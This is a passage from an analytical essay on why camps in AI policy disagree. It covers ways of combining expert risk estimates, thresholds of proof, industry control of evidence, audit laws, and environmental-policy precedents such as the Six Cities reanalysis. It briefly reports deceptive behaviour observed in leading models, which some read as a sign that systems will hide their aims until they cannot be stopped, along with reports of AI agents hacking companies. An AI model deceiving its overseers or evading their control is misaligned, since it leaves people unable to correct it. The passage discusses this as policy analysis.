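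Combining experts' estimates is harder. Two experts might be 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each estimate is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 0.32. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 in conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so that Belief and Plausibility are both about 0.04. The same two figures can therefore produce a combined Belief from 3 to 32 per cent, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chose. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who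 have read the same articles, Lohn recommends something closer to an average.

Lohn admits that having several rules with such different results is a serious shortcoming. The formula for probability is also a problem because it leaves out ignorance. An expert with a Belief of 0.001 and no evidence against catastrophe would have a probability of 1. If an analyst instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the second expert's probability would rise from 25 to about 50 per cent. An analyst cannot work out an expert's triplet from a stated probability, so they have to ask the expert for it.

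Lohn recommends essentially this. In Lohn's view, policymakers should keep asking for probabilities, but should also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers will still be guesses, and possibly worse ones, since forecasters have had far more practice with probabilities. Lohn aims more to improve how people think and communicate about risk than to make the numbers accurate. The questions add no data, but two camps could use the answers to see whether they disagree about the case for danger, the case for safety or how much is unknown.

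### Opposite conclusions from the same ignorance

Even if all the camps accepted the second expert's triplet, they could still disagree about policy, because some would act on the Belief of 0.001 and others on the Plausibility of 0.997.

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put numbers on the risk, but their position resembles the first response. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a risk "speculative" if people don't know whether the true risk is zero and research might tell them. The asteroid YR4 was speculative in this sense because it either was or wasn't on course to hit the Earth. They say nuclear war is not speculative, because a forecast of it mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, and further observation is unlikely to change that. They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss.

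They think the true risk may be zero because organisations extend trust in stages. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anybody gave it control of a factory. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophic misalignment. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. In May 2026 they restated the position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which argues that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated ones, especially where a less restrictive measure would work. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes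 a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker uses AI.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses human ability, rejects the whole category. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues first that the category is incoherent, since forecasts of nuclear war diverge too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with perfect foresight would put the chance of a nuclear war, or of an AI catastrophe, at 0 or 100 per cent. In both cases a fact nobody knows today could be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, or whether future AI systems will behave like agents with goals of their own. The paper accepts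 that AI is the harder case but treats the difference as one of degree.

I think this argument succeeds against a sharp distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. It is weaker against the intuition behind the distinction, because nobody doubts that nuclear weapons work or that governments could use them, whereas people do doubt that a misaligned AI could take control. That is a real difference in evidence, but it doesn't mean the undemonstrated risk deserves less attention, and astronomers responded to their uncertainty about YR4 by taking more measurements.

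The second objection is that the category would be dangerous even if it made sense. The AI Futures Project compares it to attitudes in early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan. "Base-raters" replied that very bad outcomes are rare and that the extrapolation required too many assumptions. The growthers were right, though the AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It argues that people should not treat great uncertainty about a danger as certainty that they are safe.

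The coronavirus is an awkward precedent, since there had been many earlier pandemics and new case counts arrived every day. One success and one false alarm are also little evidence of how often speculative warnings come true. Narayanan and Kapoor support research on AI risks, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and readiness to change course, so they aren't advising governments to act as if AI were certainly safe.

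They concede, however, that limiting who can obtain powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence while making the risks of normal technology worse by concentrating power, and that promoting open models does the reverse. This makes the objection hard to dismiss, because either policy is a bet on something nobody knows. A government that encourages open models because the evidence for superintelligence is weak is betting that it will not arrive, or at least not before the government can change course. A government that restricts them is making the opposite bet.

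*Radical Optionality* instead treats "profound uncertainty" about the abilities, benefits and risks of transformative AI as a reason for governments to prepare now. Governments need years to build the capacity to oversee such systems, which might arrive within ten years. The argument doesn't require believing that a catastrophe is likely, but it does require taking the ten-year possibility seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, therefore have less reason to hurry.

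### The charge of false precision

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, say that they take long-term risks seriously. They object to the numbers used in an argument they associate with effective altruism and with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. The argument multiplies the probability of extinction by the value of all the future lives that extinction would prevent. Even if the probability is only 1 per cent, the product is so large that no harm to people alive today can outweigh it.

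Müller and Spielkamp object that the probability in this calculation comes from polling experts about something unprecedented, but people treat it like the frequency of heads in a series of coin tosses. They say the method may also favour dangers with a short causal chain that is easy to model. Human rights violations could erode democracy, which could prevent countries from cooperating, which could leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. Müller and Spielkamp consider this longer chain about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and say longtermists pay it much less attention. They also argue that some moral claims, such as a person's right to dignity, can't be expressed as quantities, so a calculation that appears neutral leaves them out.

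The first complaint is right about how people read the numbers, but it doesn't make the calculation illegitimate. Decision theorists have worked with personal probabilities since the 1950s. The case for putting AI first also depends less than it seems on counting future generations. A 1 per cent chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who rejects longtermism entirely could still put AI first if they believed the 1 per cent figure, so the question is still whether anyone should believe it. The complaint about causal chains has the same weakness as its target, because "comparably plausible" is a personal judgement too. Müller and Spielkamp acknowledge that establishing how common the bias is would take empirical research.

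Their objection also applies to Lohn's proposal. A triplet such as [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] looks more exact than "25 per cent", and Lohn expects that high figures for Plausibility may prompt more aggressive policy. Müller and Spielkamp would probably see this as the same mistake in a different notation. The point about dignity is different, because no measurement or method of expressing uncertainty will settle how a government should weigh a violated right today against a possible catastrophe later.

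### A dispute about causes

*Why They Disagree*, the December 2025 study of the Lex Fridman podcast by Truong, Puranam and Koçak, found that the camps do not differ mainly in their values, contrary to what the last point suggests. If they did, evidence would not bring them together even if it were available. The researchers extracted 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from 463 transcripts. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for the premise where the reasoning first diverged.

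On extinction, pessimistic speakers thought advanced AI would develop properties its designers could not anticipate, while optimistic speakers thought designers could determine how it behaves. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued on the podcast that a desire to dominate is not a necessary part of intelligence, that progress will be gradual, and that AI will become safe as jet engines did, through decades of small improvements. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued that nobody can adequately control a superintelligence. On jobs, speakers disagreed about whether the history of earlier technologies applies to AI. The researchers found no significant disagreement over moral values on either subject.

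This result calls for caution because about 88 per cent of the speakers were men, and most of those who discussed AI risk were academics or technology executives. The few speakers from government and policy were more pessimistic than the academics. Including more people who put discrimination and workers' rights first might have revealed more moral disagreement, since Bristow and colleagues did find a difference in values between the risk-focused and present-harms camps.

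The method could also have biased the result towards causal explanations. The language models had to infer premises that speakers had left unsaid, and on extinction these usually included the crucial causal premises. Koçak and colleagues had found in earlier work that language models diagnose conflicts nearly as well as people do but attribute too many of them to causal beliefs. Two doctoral students checked 109 of the extracted arguments in November 2025, and at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of them. That is a decent result for the extraction, but it doesn't rule out the bias.

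If the finding holds, it is encouraging in one respect, because Koçak and Puranam have argued that research can resolve differences over facts and causes, while differences over morals call for negotiation. But it is discouraging for learning across coalitions, which requires a shared theory according to Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's hypothesis. The camps disagree about how a capable AI system comes to behave as it does, so they have no agreed way to use tests on today's models to make forecasts about later ones.

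For example, researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. People who expect superintelligence see this as an early sign of systems that will hide their aims until nobody can stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as an engineering problem that developers already test for and that better AI will help them detect. More observations of the same kind would fit both theories equally well.

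An experiment that could distinguish between the theories would be more useful. Before training a model, developers could publicly predict what it will be able to do and how it will behave under pressure, and outsiders could then check those predictions. Frequent surprises would count against the claim that designers determine what they get, and a long run of accurate predictions would support it. Either side could still argue that much more capable systems will be different, just as the scientists in Weinberg's example could disagree about the effects of doses lower than any tested.

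## The view that demanding evidence first favours one side

If governments wait while researchers look for better tests, existing law stays in force, which suits people who want no new rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect certain risks and protects the companies that would face regulation. If they are right, the standard of proof is part of the dispute, so the coalitions can't rely on it to settle their other disagreements.

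### Two ways of being wrong

When regulators demand more evidence before acting, they respond to fewer false alarms but fail to act on more real dangers.

Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a town's only bridge and can't tell whether it is serious. Closing a sound bridge would waste £1 million. Leaving an unsound one open would cost £99 million more than closing it. If *p* is the probability that the bridge is unsound, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × £1 million from closing it and *p* × £99 million from leaving it open. The two are equal when *p* is 1 per cent, so the council should close the bridge if it thinks the chance is any higher. In general, where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed danger:

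threshold = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the bridge leads to a hospital, so that a needless closure would cost £33 million, and *M* is unchanged, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. A council that insists on "more likely than not" is in effect treating the two mistakes as equally costly.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. One objection is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide. Rudner replied that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis. Even if scientists can avoid the judgement, governments can't,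 because doing nothing is also a decision.

The camps would put very different numbers into the formula. For the risk-focused camp, *M* includes human extinction, so the threshold is tiny. For the pro-development camp, *F* includes the deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented, so the threshold is much higher. Two people could agree that a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real and still disagree about whether to act. Their views on how serious each mistake would be are close to policy core beliefs, so more data would probably not end that disagreement.

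The opposite extreme is also a problem. As *M* grows without limit, the formula's threshold falls towards zero, so almost any story about a catastrophe would justify almost any rule.

### Risks that are hard to document

Some risks are much easier to study than others. Developers can train a language model not to insult a demographic group, and testers can easily check whether the training worked. But Casper and colleagues point out that such models still express subtler biases in how they describe people. They also cite a review that found many tests for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. A high standard of proof can therefore work against the present-harms camp as well as the risk-focused one. Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, dismissed action on AI discrimination, saying there was no "massive evidence" of it.

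Unprecedented risks have a different problem, since a good record may only mean that the disaster hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. This example supports Casper and colleagues less than it seems to, because the warnings were evidence of danger, but the engineers gave too much weight to the earlier flights.

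Researchers' backgrounds also affect what they look for. Western work on fairness in AI concentrates on race and gender, but in India caste, religion and language matter at least as much. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, only two per cent of which mentioned any negative potential of the technology. A search of the literature will therefore turn up far more about what AI can do than about the people it harms. This doesn't show that the researchers were hiding anything, since most technical papers have no reason to discuss social harm.

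### Companies' control of the evidence

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so other developers could learn little from it.

Companies appear to have made little lasting progress on openness since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave them an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of the fall may come from a change in the criteria, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* acknowledges.

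The best evidence of how companies can shape research comes from social media. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe several methods, most of which involve no fraud. A company can keep awkward findings private, publish the flattering ones, fund academics who already favour its approach, and restrict everyone else's access to data.

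A company can also choose the statistical threshold. Meta's researchers once accepted *p* < 0.1 as enough to report a benefit to users' well-being, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that large less than one time in ten. A later collaboration between Meta and academics found a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The raw *p* was 0.015, but correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The result would have counted as significant under the threshold Meta had used for well-being. Such corrections are good practice when a study tests many outcomes, so this isn't evidence of misconduct, but it does show how the choice of threshold can decide whether an effect enters the scientific record.

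During the same collaboration, Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content and didn't disclose them when the first results came out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody is measuring pollution.

Outsiders can test a released AI model directly, whereas Meta gave them no tools for probing its algorithms. But they still can't see how millions of people use the model, or examine models the company hasn't released.

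The psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias have proposed changing the incentives. Under their proposal, as the University of Cambridge described it in April 2025, governments would need less evidence to start testing remedies if a company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own safety tests. A company that now benefits from outsiders' ignorance would then be harmed by it. The lower standard would apply only to testing remedies, a much smaller step than banning a product.

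### Tobacco, fossil fuels and false alarms

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess who made three similar statements. A doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action". In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, opposing SB 1047, wrote that AI's risks might justify precaution but "current evidence suggests otherwise". The paper also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped the company delay action on smoking and later broke with it. Green called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

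The similarity is striking but proves little, since people also ask for evidence when a danger is imaginary. The cases also differ in an important way. Tobacco companies concealed research on the harm their products did, and Exxon accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s but chose not to disclose its predictions. Nobody has shown that AI companies are hiding comparable proof of a coming catastrophe, and some of their leaders publicly warn of one.

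Those warnings may also benefit the companies. Hiscott mentions the cynical interpretation that executives stress the danger to present themselves as the only people who can manage it, which could give them more influence over their own regulation. Large developers can also afford to comply with safety rules more easily than small ones. A low standard of proof can therefore benefit large developers.

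Casper and colleagues make a more specific complaint about the 2024 statement on evidence-based AI policy by Bommasani and sixteen others. Five signatories, including a vice-president at Meta, had company ties that the statement did not list. The group's 2025 *Science* paper disclosed many such ties. The omission was a failing, but it doesn't refute the group's arguments.

The tobacco comparison also leaves out precautions that proved unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had presented as needless regulation. They confirmed only four as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu campaign in the United States, restrictions on saccharin and on food irradiation, and the response to a maize disease. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the science was unsettled. They conclude that the fear of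 false alarms is misplaced.

That conclusion depends on a demanding test. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected danger didn't exist, so unsettled cases such as mobile phones didn't count. A critic could say that they found few false alarms because they demanded strong proof, which is the same complaint that Casper and colleagues make about AI risk. The study shows that lists of supposed overreactions are unreliable, but not how often precaution in general is mistaken. Mistaken precautions can also do serious harm. The swine flu campaign caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health threats.

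### Missing evidence in New York and Australia

In May 2025 a group of trade associations and think tanks tried to stop New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported on their letter, and R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* contains the text. The signatories called the bill "premature" and said its supporters had not shown that it would make AI meaningfully safer. They contrasted its "speculative benefits" with harms that were "all too real".

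But those harms were forecasts too. The letter's signatories warned that the bill could discourage investment and slow start-ups, without measuring either effect. They asked for evidence of the danger while relying on plausible reasoning about the bill's harms.

In a letter organised by two campaign groups, supporters called the bill "minimalist guardrails" and noted that it covered only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to techyes' *Parents call for new york governor to sign landmark ai safety bill*. This limit weakens the argument about start-ups, although the bill could still affect small firms that build on a large developer's model. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul eventually signed a rewritten version much more favourable to the companies.

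Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy and had no AI product to protect, recommended in August 2025 that the government pause work on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI until it understood the gaps in existing law. The commission said new AI-specific rules should be "a last resort" because AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. It admitted in its final report that the size of the gain was uncertain, as Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies* notes. It also cited evidence that Europe's data protection law had been costly and had reduced innovation.

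The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* agreed that studying the gaps was important but objected that people could suffer significant harm in the meantime. The Australian Government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and put the ten proposed guardrails on hold (Johnson 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). Looking for gaps before legislating is a reasonable way to avoid a useless law, but it leaves the people affected to bear the harm from any mistake while the review continues.

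By September 2026 some legislators thought there was enough evidence to act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called reports of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot" and asked AI developers to agree on a slower pace. The following month the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a package of AI bills in New York City. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued that the bills would impose burdens "without commensurate benefits" and that the city should consider whether it needed them now that the state had the RAISE Act.

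### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues want governments to take evidence into account. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

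The bridge example shows why this might appeal to both sides. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the bridge is unsound, and a £100,000 inspection would settle whether it is. Without the inspection, the council should close the bridge if a needless closure costs £1 million, at an expected loss of £900,000, and leave it open if a needless closure costs £33 million, at an expected loss of £9.9 million. The inspection costs less than either expected loss. But it has to give the right answer, and the bridge has to stand until it is finished, and neither is certain in the case of advanced AI.

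The paper proposes fifteen such measures. By its count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute. The measures rely heavily on written records, partly because lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent might find the documents in a lawsuit. Most of the measures resemble those in the *Science* paper.

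| Measure | *Science* paper | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tests before release | Governments should encourage them | Governments can require them |
| Outside testing | Developers should work with trusted testers | Governments can require an independent report |
| Disclosure | Required, especially to the public | Required, with redactions for the public |
| Harm after release | More monitoring and clear reporting standards | Developers must monitor and report |
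| Independent research | Legal protection for researchers | Developers must say whether they protect researchers |
| Model registration, whistleblower protection | Not proposed | Proposed |
| Stronger defences outside AI, expert consensus | Proposed | Not among the fifteen |

The two groups differ mainly over compulsion. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a defendant's safety records with those of its competitors, so that a careless company would have something to lose. They also accept using computing power to decide which developers must file paperwork, because at worst some would file it unnecessarily. The *Science* paper warns against relying on that measure alone.

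Legislators have since adopted much of what the two lists share. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Independent audits have met more resistance. The groups that called the RAISE Act premature also objected to its annual audits, which would have produced some of the missing evidence. *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) records that California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to the California State Senate.

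Someone can sincerely want better evidence and still oppose an audit because it costs too much. Companies may also fear that the results will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the rules would tighten only if policymakers found the evidence persuasive. That reply might reassure a sceptical company more if policymakers also promised to relax the rules when the results were good, but none of the fifteen measures commits them to that.

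## Whether accepted data have changed opponents' minds in other policy fields

Audits and safety tests will narrow the dispute over AI only if people change their minds when the results contradict their views. Environmental policy has a much longer record than AI policy of whether people do this, because its coalitions have argued over measurements for decades.

### What tests of the framework have found

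*Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009) reviewed 80 applications of the advocacy coalition framework spanning nearly 20 years. Researchers had tested the hypothesis on accepted data less often than the hypotheses on conflict and forums, but more often than those on natural systems and policy brokers. Weible and Nohrstedt summarise the review as finding that learning within a coalition reinforced its members' existing beliefs, and that results on learning between coalitions were mixed. One 2006 study found learning between coalitions on secondary beliefs, as the framework predicts, but also on policy core beliefs, contrary to the framework's prediction.

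Researchers have used the framework far more since then but have learned little more about this question. Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, counted another 161 applications between 2007 and 2014. Yet Gerlak, Heikkila and Weible, in *Learning About Learning in Contested Policy Contexts*, wrote that the framework's research on learning "has stagnated". A likely reason, which Moyson (2013) points to in *Policy relevance and the valence of interests*, is that most studies use learning to explain why a policy changed and don't ask what makes people learn. A researcher who starts from a changed law and looks back for learning will tend to miss the disputes in which good data changed nothing. Moyson surveyed 413 Belgian policymakers to find out what makes people learn, but studied the effect of their interests and not of data.

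A direct test would compare disputes that were about equally heated but had data of different quality. Researchers would check that both sides accepted the data and would record people's beliefs before and after. Studies like this are hard to find.

A fairly close case concerns the national forests of the Pacific Northwest. In 1994, after years of conflict over logging, the Clinton administration adopted a plan that put species conservation ahead of timber. Scientists drew up the plan and included a programme to test its assumptions, so participants had plenty of research to learn from. For a master's thesis, *Policy-Oriented Learning Among National Forest Stakeholders in the Pacific Northwest*, Lange (2016) interviewed 20 people who had been involved since at least the late 1980s.

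Sixteen of the interviewees had revised a belief about forest policy. Lange's percentages imply that 14 had revised a secondary belief and seven a policy core belief; five had revised both. Narrow beliefs changed more often than broad ones, as Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would expect. But science was not a major influence. Most interviewees said they had changed their minds because of how conflicts were resolved, their experience of carrying out the plan, or the environmental and social conditions they saw around them.

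This is evidence against the idea that plentiful science is enough to change opponents' minds. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis about science, because Lange was testing the one about conflict and had no comparison group from a dispute with little science. People also find it hard to say why they changed their minds over two decades, and someone who credits experience may have learned from research what to look for.

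### Sarewitz's case that science makes disputes worse

Sarewitz (2004) argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that research can prolong a dispute even when all the scientists do their jobs well. Climate change, for example, involves weather, energy, farming and public health, each with its own experts and findings. Nobody can combine all the findings into a complete picture, so people choose which ones matter, and their values influence the choice. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". Each side can find sound facts that support its position, and further research gives both sides more to choose from.

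Sarewitz thinks scientific disciplines make this worse because they carry values. In 2001 the microbial ecologist Ignacio Chapela and a graduate student, David Quist, reported that genes from engineered maize had entered native Mexican varieties, although Mexico had banned the engineered crop. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, thought their laboratory methods were so bad that the paper was worthless. Allison Snow, who studies how genes spread between plant populations, agreed that half the paper was weak but thought the other half was well supported. Genetic engineers try to control particular organisms, while ecologists look for unplanned effects on whole systems. Sarewitz thinks this difference, more than money or politics, explains why the two groups disagreed about the paper.

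Research can also increase uncertainty. The US government wanted to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada and needed to know how fast water moved through the rock. In the early 1980s hydrologists estimated 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Later studies reduced this to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, which was low enough to meet safety standards, and the estimate stayed there for more than a decade. Then the Department of Energy, under pressure from critics, dug a tunnel to take samples. Water 300 metres down contained radioactive isotopes from Cold War bomb tests, so it had taken less than 50 years to get there. Seven outside experts put the rate at 1 to 30 millimetres a year.

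I don't think that was a failure of research. The department that wanted the site had paid for the studies behind the low estimate. Outsiders gave a wider range that may well have been more accurate, although attempts to repeat the isotope analysis gave inconsistent results. When people share an employer, their agreement is weak evidence that a question is tractable.

Sarewitz's argument conflicts less with the tractability hypothesis than it appears to. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expect data to help when the sides share a theory, and in most of Sarewitz's cases the sides don't share one. The main disagreement is about whether more research can produce a shared theory. Sarewitz thinks high stakes make a shared theory less likely to emerge from research, because they bring in more disciplines and institutions with competing interests. If he is right, the hypothesis could be true but of little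 use in the most important disputes.

There is little evidence for this effect of high stakes. In 1985 seismologists gave a 95 per cent probability that an earthquake would hit a thinly populated part of California by 1993, and it still hadn't happened by the end of 2003. Sarewitz is only guessing when he suggests they would have been less confident about San Francisco. He also chose cases in which the controversy had continued, so they don't show how often research ends one.

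Sarewitz wants people to settle their conflicts of values through politics before they ask science for help. His model is the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where the certified margin was 537 votes and more than 175,000 ballots went uncounted. An unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots were treated as valid. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without anyone establishing the true count. But a court can't settle a factual question such as whether dirty air kills people.

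### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1993 Harvard researchers published a study that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. The death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Two years later a study of 552,138 adults, using American Cancer Society data, found that the death rate was 17 per cent higher in the cities with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on the two studies when it set new limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across.

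The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups attacked the studies, according to Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* (2000). Some scientists suspected that other pollutants or unhealthier lifestyles in the dirtier cities explained the deaths. Opponents also complained that they couldn't check the data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and TruckingInfo's *New diesel research said to vindicate EPA* reported that they declined to give the raw data to industry lawyers.

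Harvard and the American Cancer Society instead asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute, founded in 1980, typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make and sell motor vehicles and engines. Its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the procedure in detail.

The institute's board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the work. It ruled out anyone who had taken part in the original studies, but not everyone who had spoken publicly about the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. The panel held a workshop for 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, to identify the objections worth testing. It then chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa from 13 applicants, after checking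 whether they had advocated for or against the limits or had close ties to the original researchers.

In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on access to the data. Krewski's team had to keep the data on a secure system and return or dispose of all copies at the end. A board with members from industry, government, universities and non-governmental organisations commented on the analysis plan, and the institute presented it for public comment that April. The original researchers answered questions and had the right to publish a response, but they did none of the reanalysis. Another panel reviewed the results.

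Krewski's team found a few errors in the data, none of which made much difference. It put the risk of death in the most polluted of the six cities at 1.28 times that in the least polluted, compared with 1.26 in the original study. For the American Cancer Society data, it got 1.18, compared with the original 1.17. The team also tested more than 30 other possible explanations, from altitude to health services.

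The team still found a link between particles and deaths, but it was weaker in some of the tests. In the Six Cities data, the link fell substantially when the team accounted for the general decline in particle levels during the study. In the American Cancer Society data, it shrank when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and when they included sulphur dioxide, which had its own link to deaths. The team concluded that more than one component of city air might be responsible. The reviewers added that no single study of this kind could establish the cause.

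Both sides could use these findings, and both kept fighting. A federal court had thrown out the limits on legal grounds while accepting the science, and a later Supreme Court decision allowed the EPA to proceed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to the rule, acknowledged the "extensive reanalysis" in *The Ongoing Clean Air Debate* but still stressed critics' doubts about the health benefits. Environmental groups wanted the EPA to go further. The American Lung Association and others sued it in 2003 for taking too long over its next review, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists criticize EPA chief* (2008). When the EPA left the annual limit unchanged in 2006, the Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA Announces Particulate Pollution Standards that Fail to Protect Human Health* (2006) accused it of ignoring overwhelming evidence.

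Still, the scientific debate had changed by 2006. In *The Science on the Health Effects of Particulate Matter Air Pollution*, the institute's president told the Senate that researchers had confirmed many of the earlier studies (Greenbaum, 2006). Important questions now included whether there was a safe level of exposure and which particles were most toxic. Several industries were helping to pay for research on toxicity. They may have accepted that some particles were harmful, or each may only have hoped to show that its own were not.

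The dispute over access resumed in 2013, when Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, subpoenaed the EPA for the data. It was the committee's first subpoena in 21 years, according to its *Committee Investigation into EPA's Secret Science*. Smith complained in a letter published by the House Science Committee (2013) that "only a select few" could analyse the data. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's senior Democrat, had already pointed out in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Expresses Serious Concerns over EPA Subpoena* that the reanalysis took 30 researchers three years. A Harvard official told The Harvard Crimson that people could identify participants by matching the data with death records.

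Harvard researchers later avoided the problem by using Medicare data, which outsiders can access much more easily. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes their 2017 study, which found that fine particles raised death rates even below the legal limit. In 2024 the EPA lowered that limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the participants before and after the reanalysis, so it is hard to say how many minds it changed. The best case for learning across coalitions concerns a secondary belief, whether the original researchers had analysed their data correctly. There is little sign that people changed their policy core beliefs about how far the government should restrict industry to protect health. The EPA had also set its limits before the reanalysis began, so the reanalysis could at most help keep them in place.

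### Experiments on political beliefs

Lobbyists and politicians have unusually strong reasons not to change their minds. Members of the public may find it easier. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested how the public responds to political evidence in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, and the method has also been used on AI risk. Bowes, Clark and colleagues disagreed about whether conservatives resist evidence more than liberals do, both sides resist it equally, or extremists resist it most.

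A group of researchers listed 44 measures of rigid thinking, and the only one they all considered good was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. They also tested political statements and sources on about 2,000 people to find ones that didn't favour either side. In the two main studies, 6,181 Americans rated, from 0 to 100, the accuracy of statements such as the claim that the economy does better under Democratic presidents. They then read a short account of supporting research and rated the statements again.

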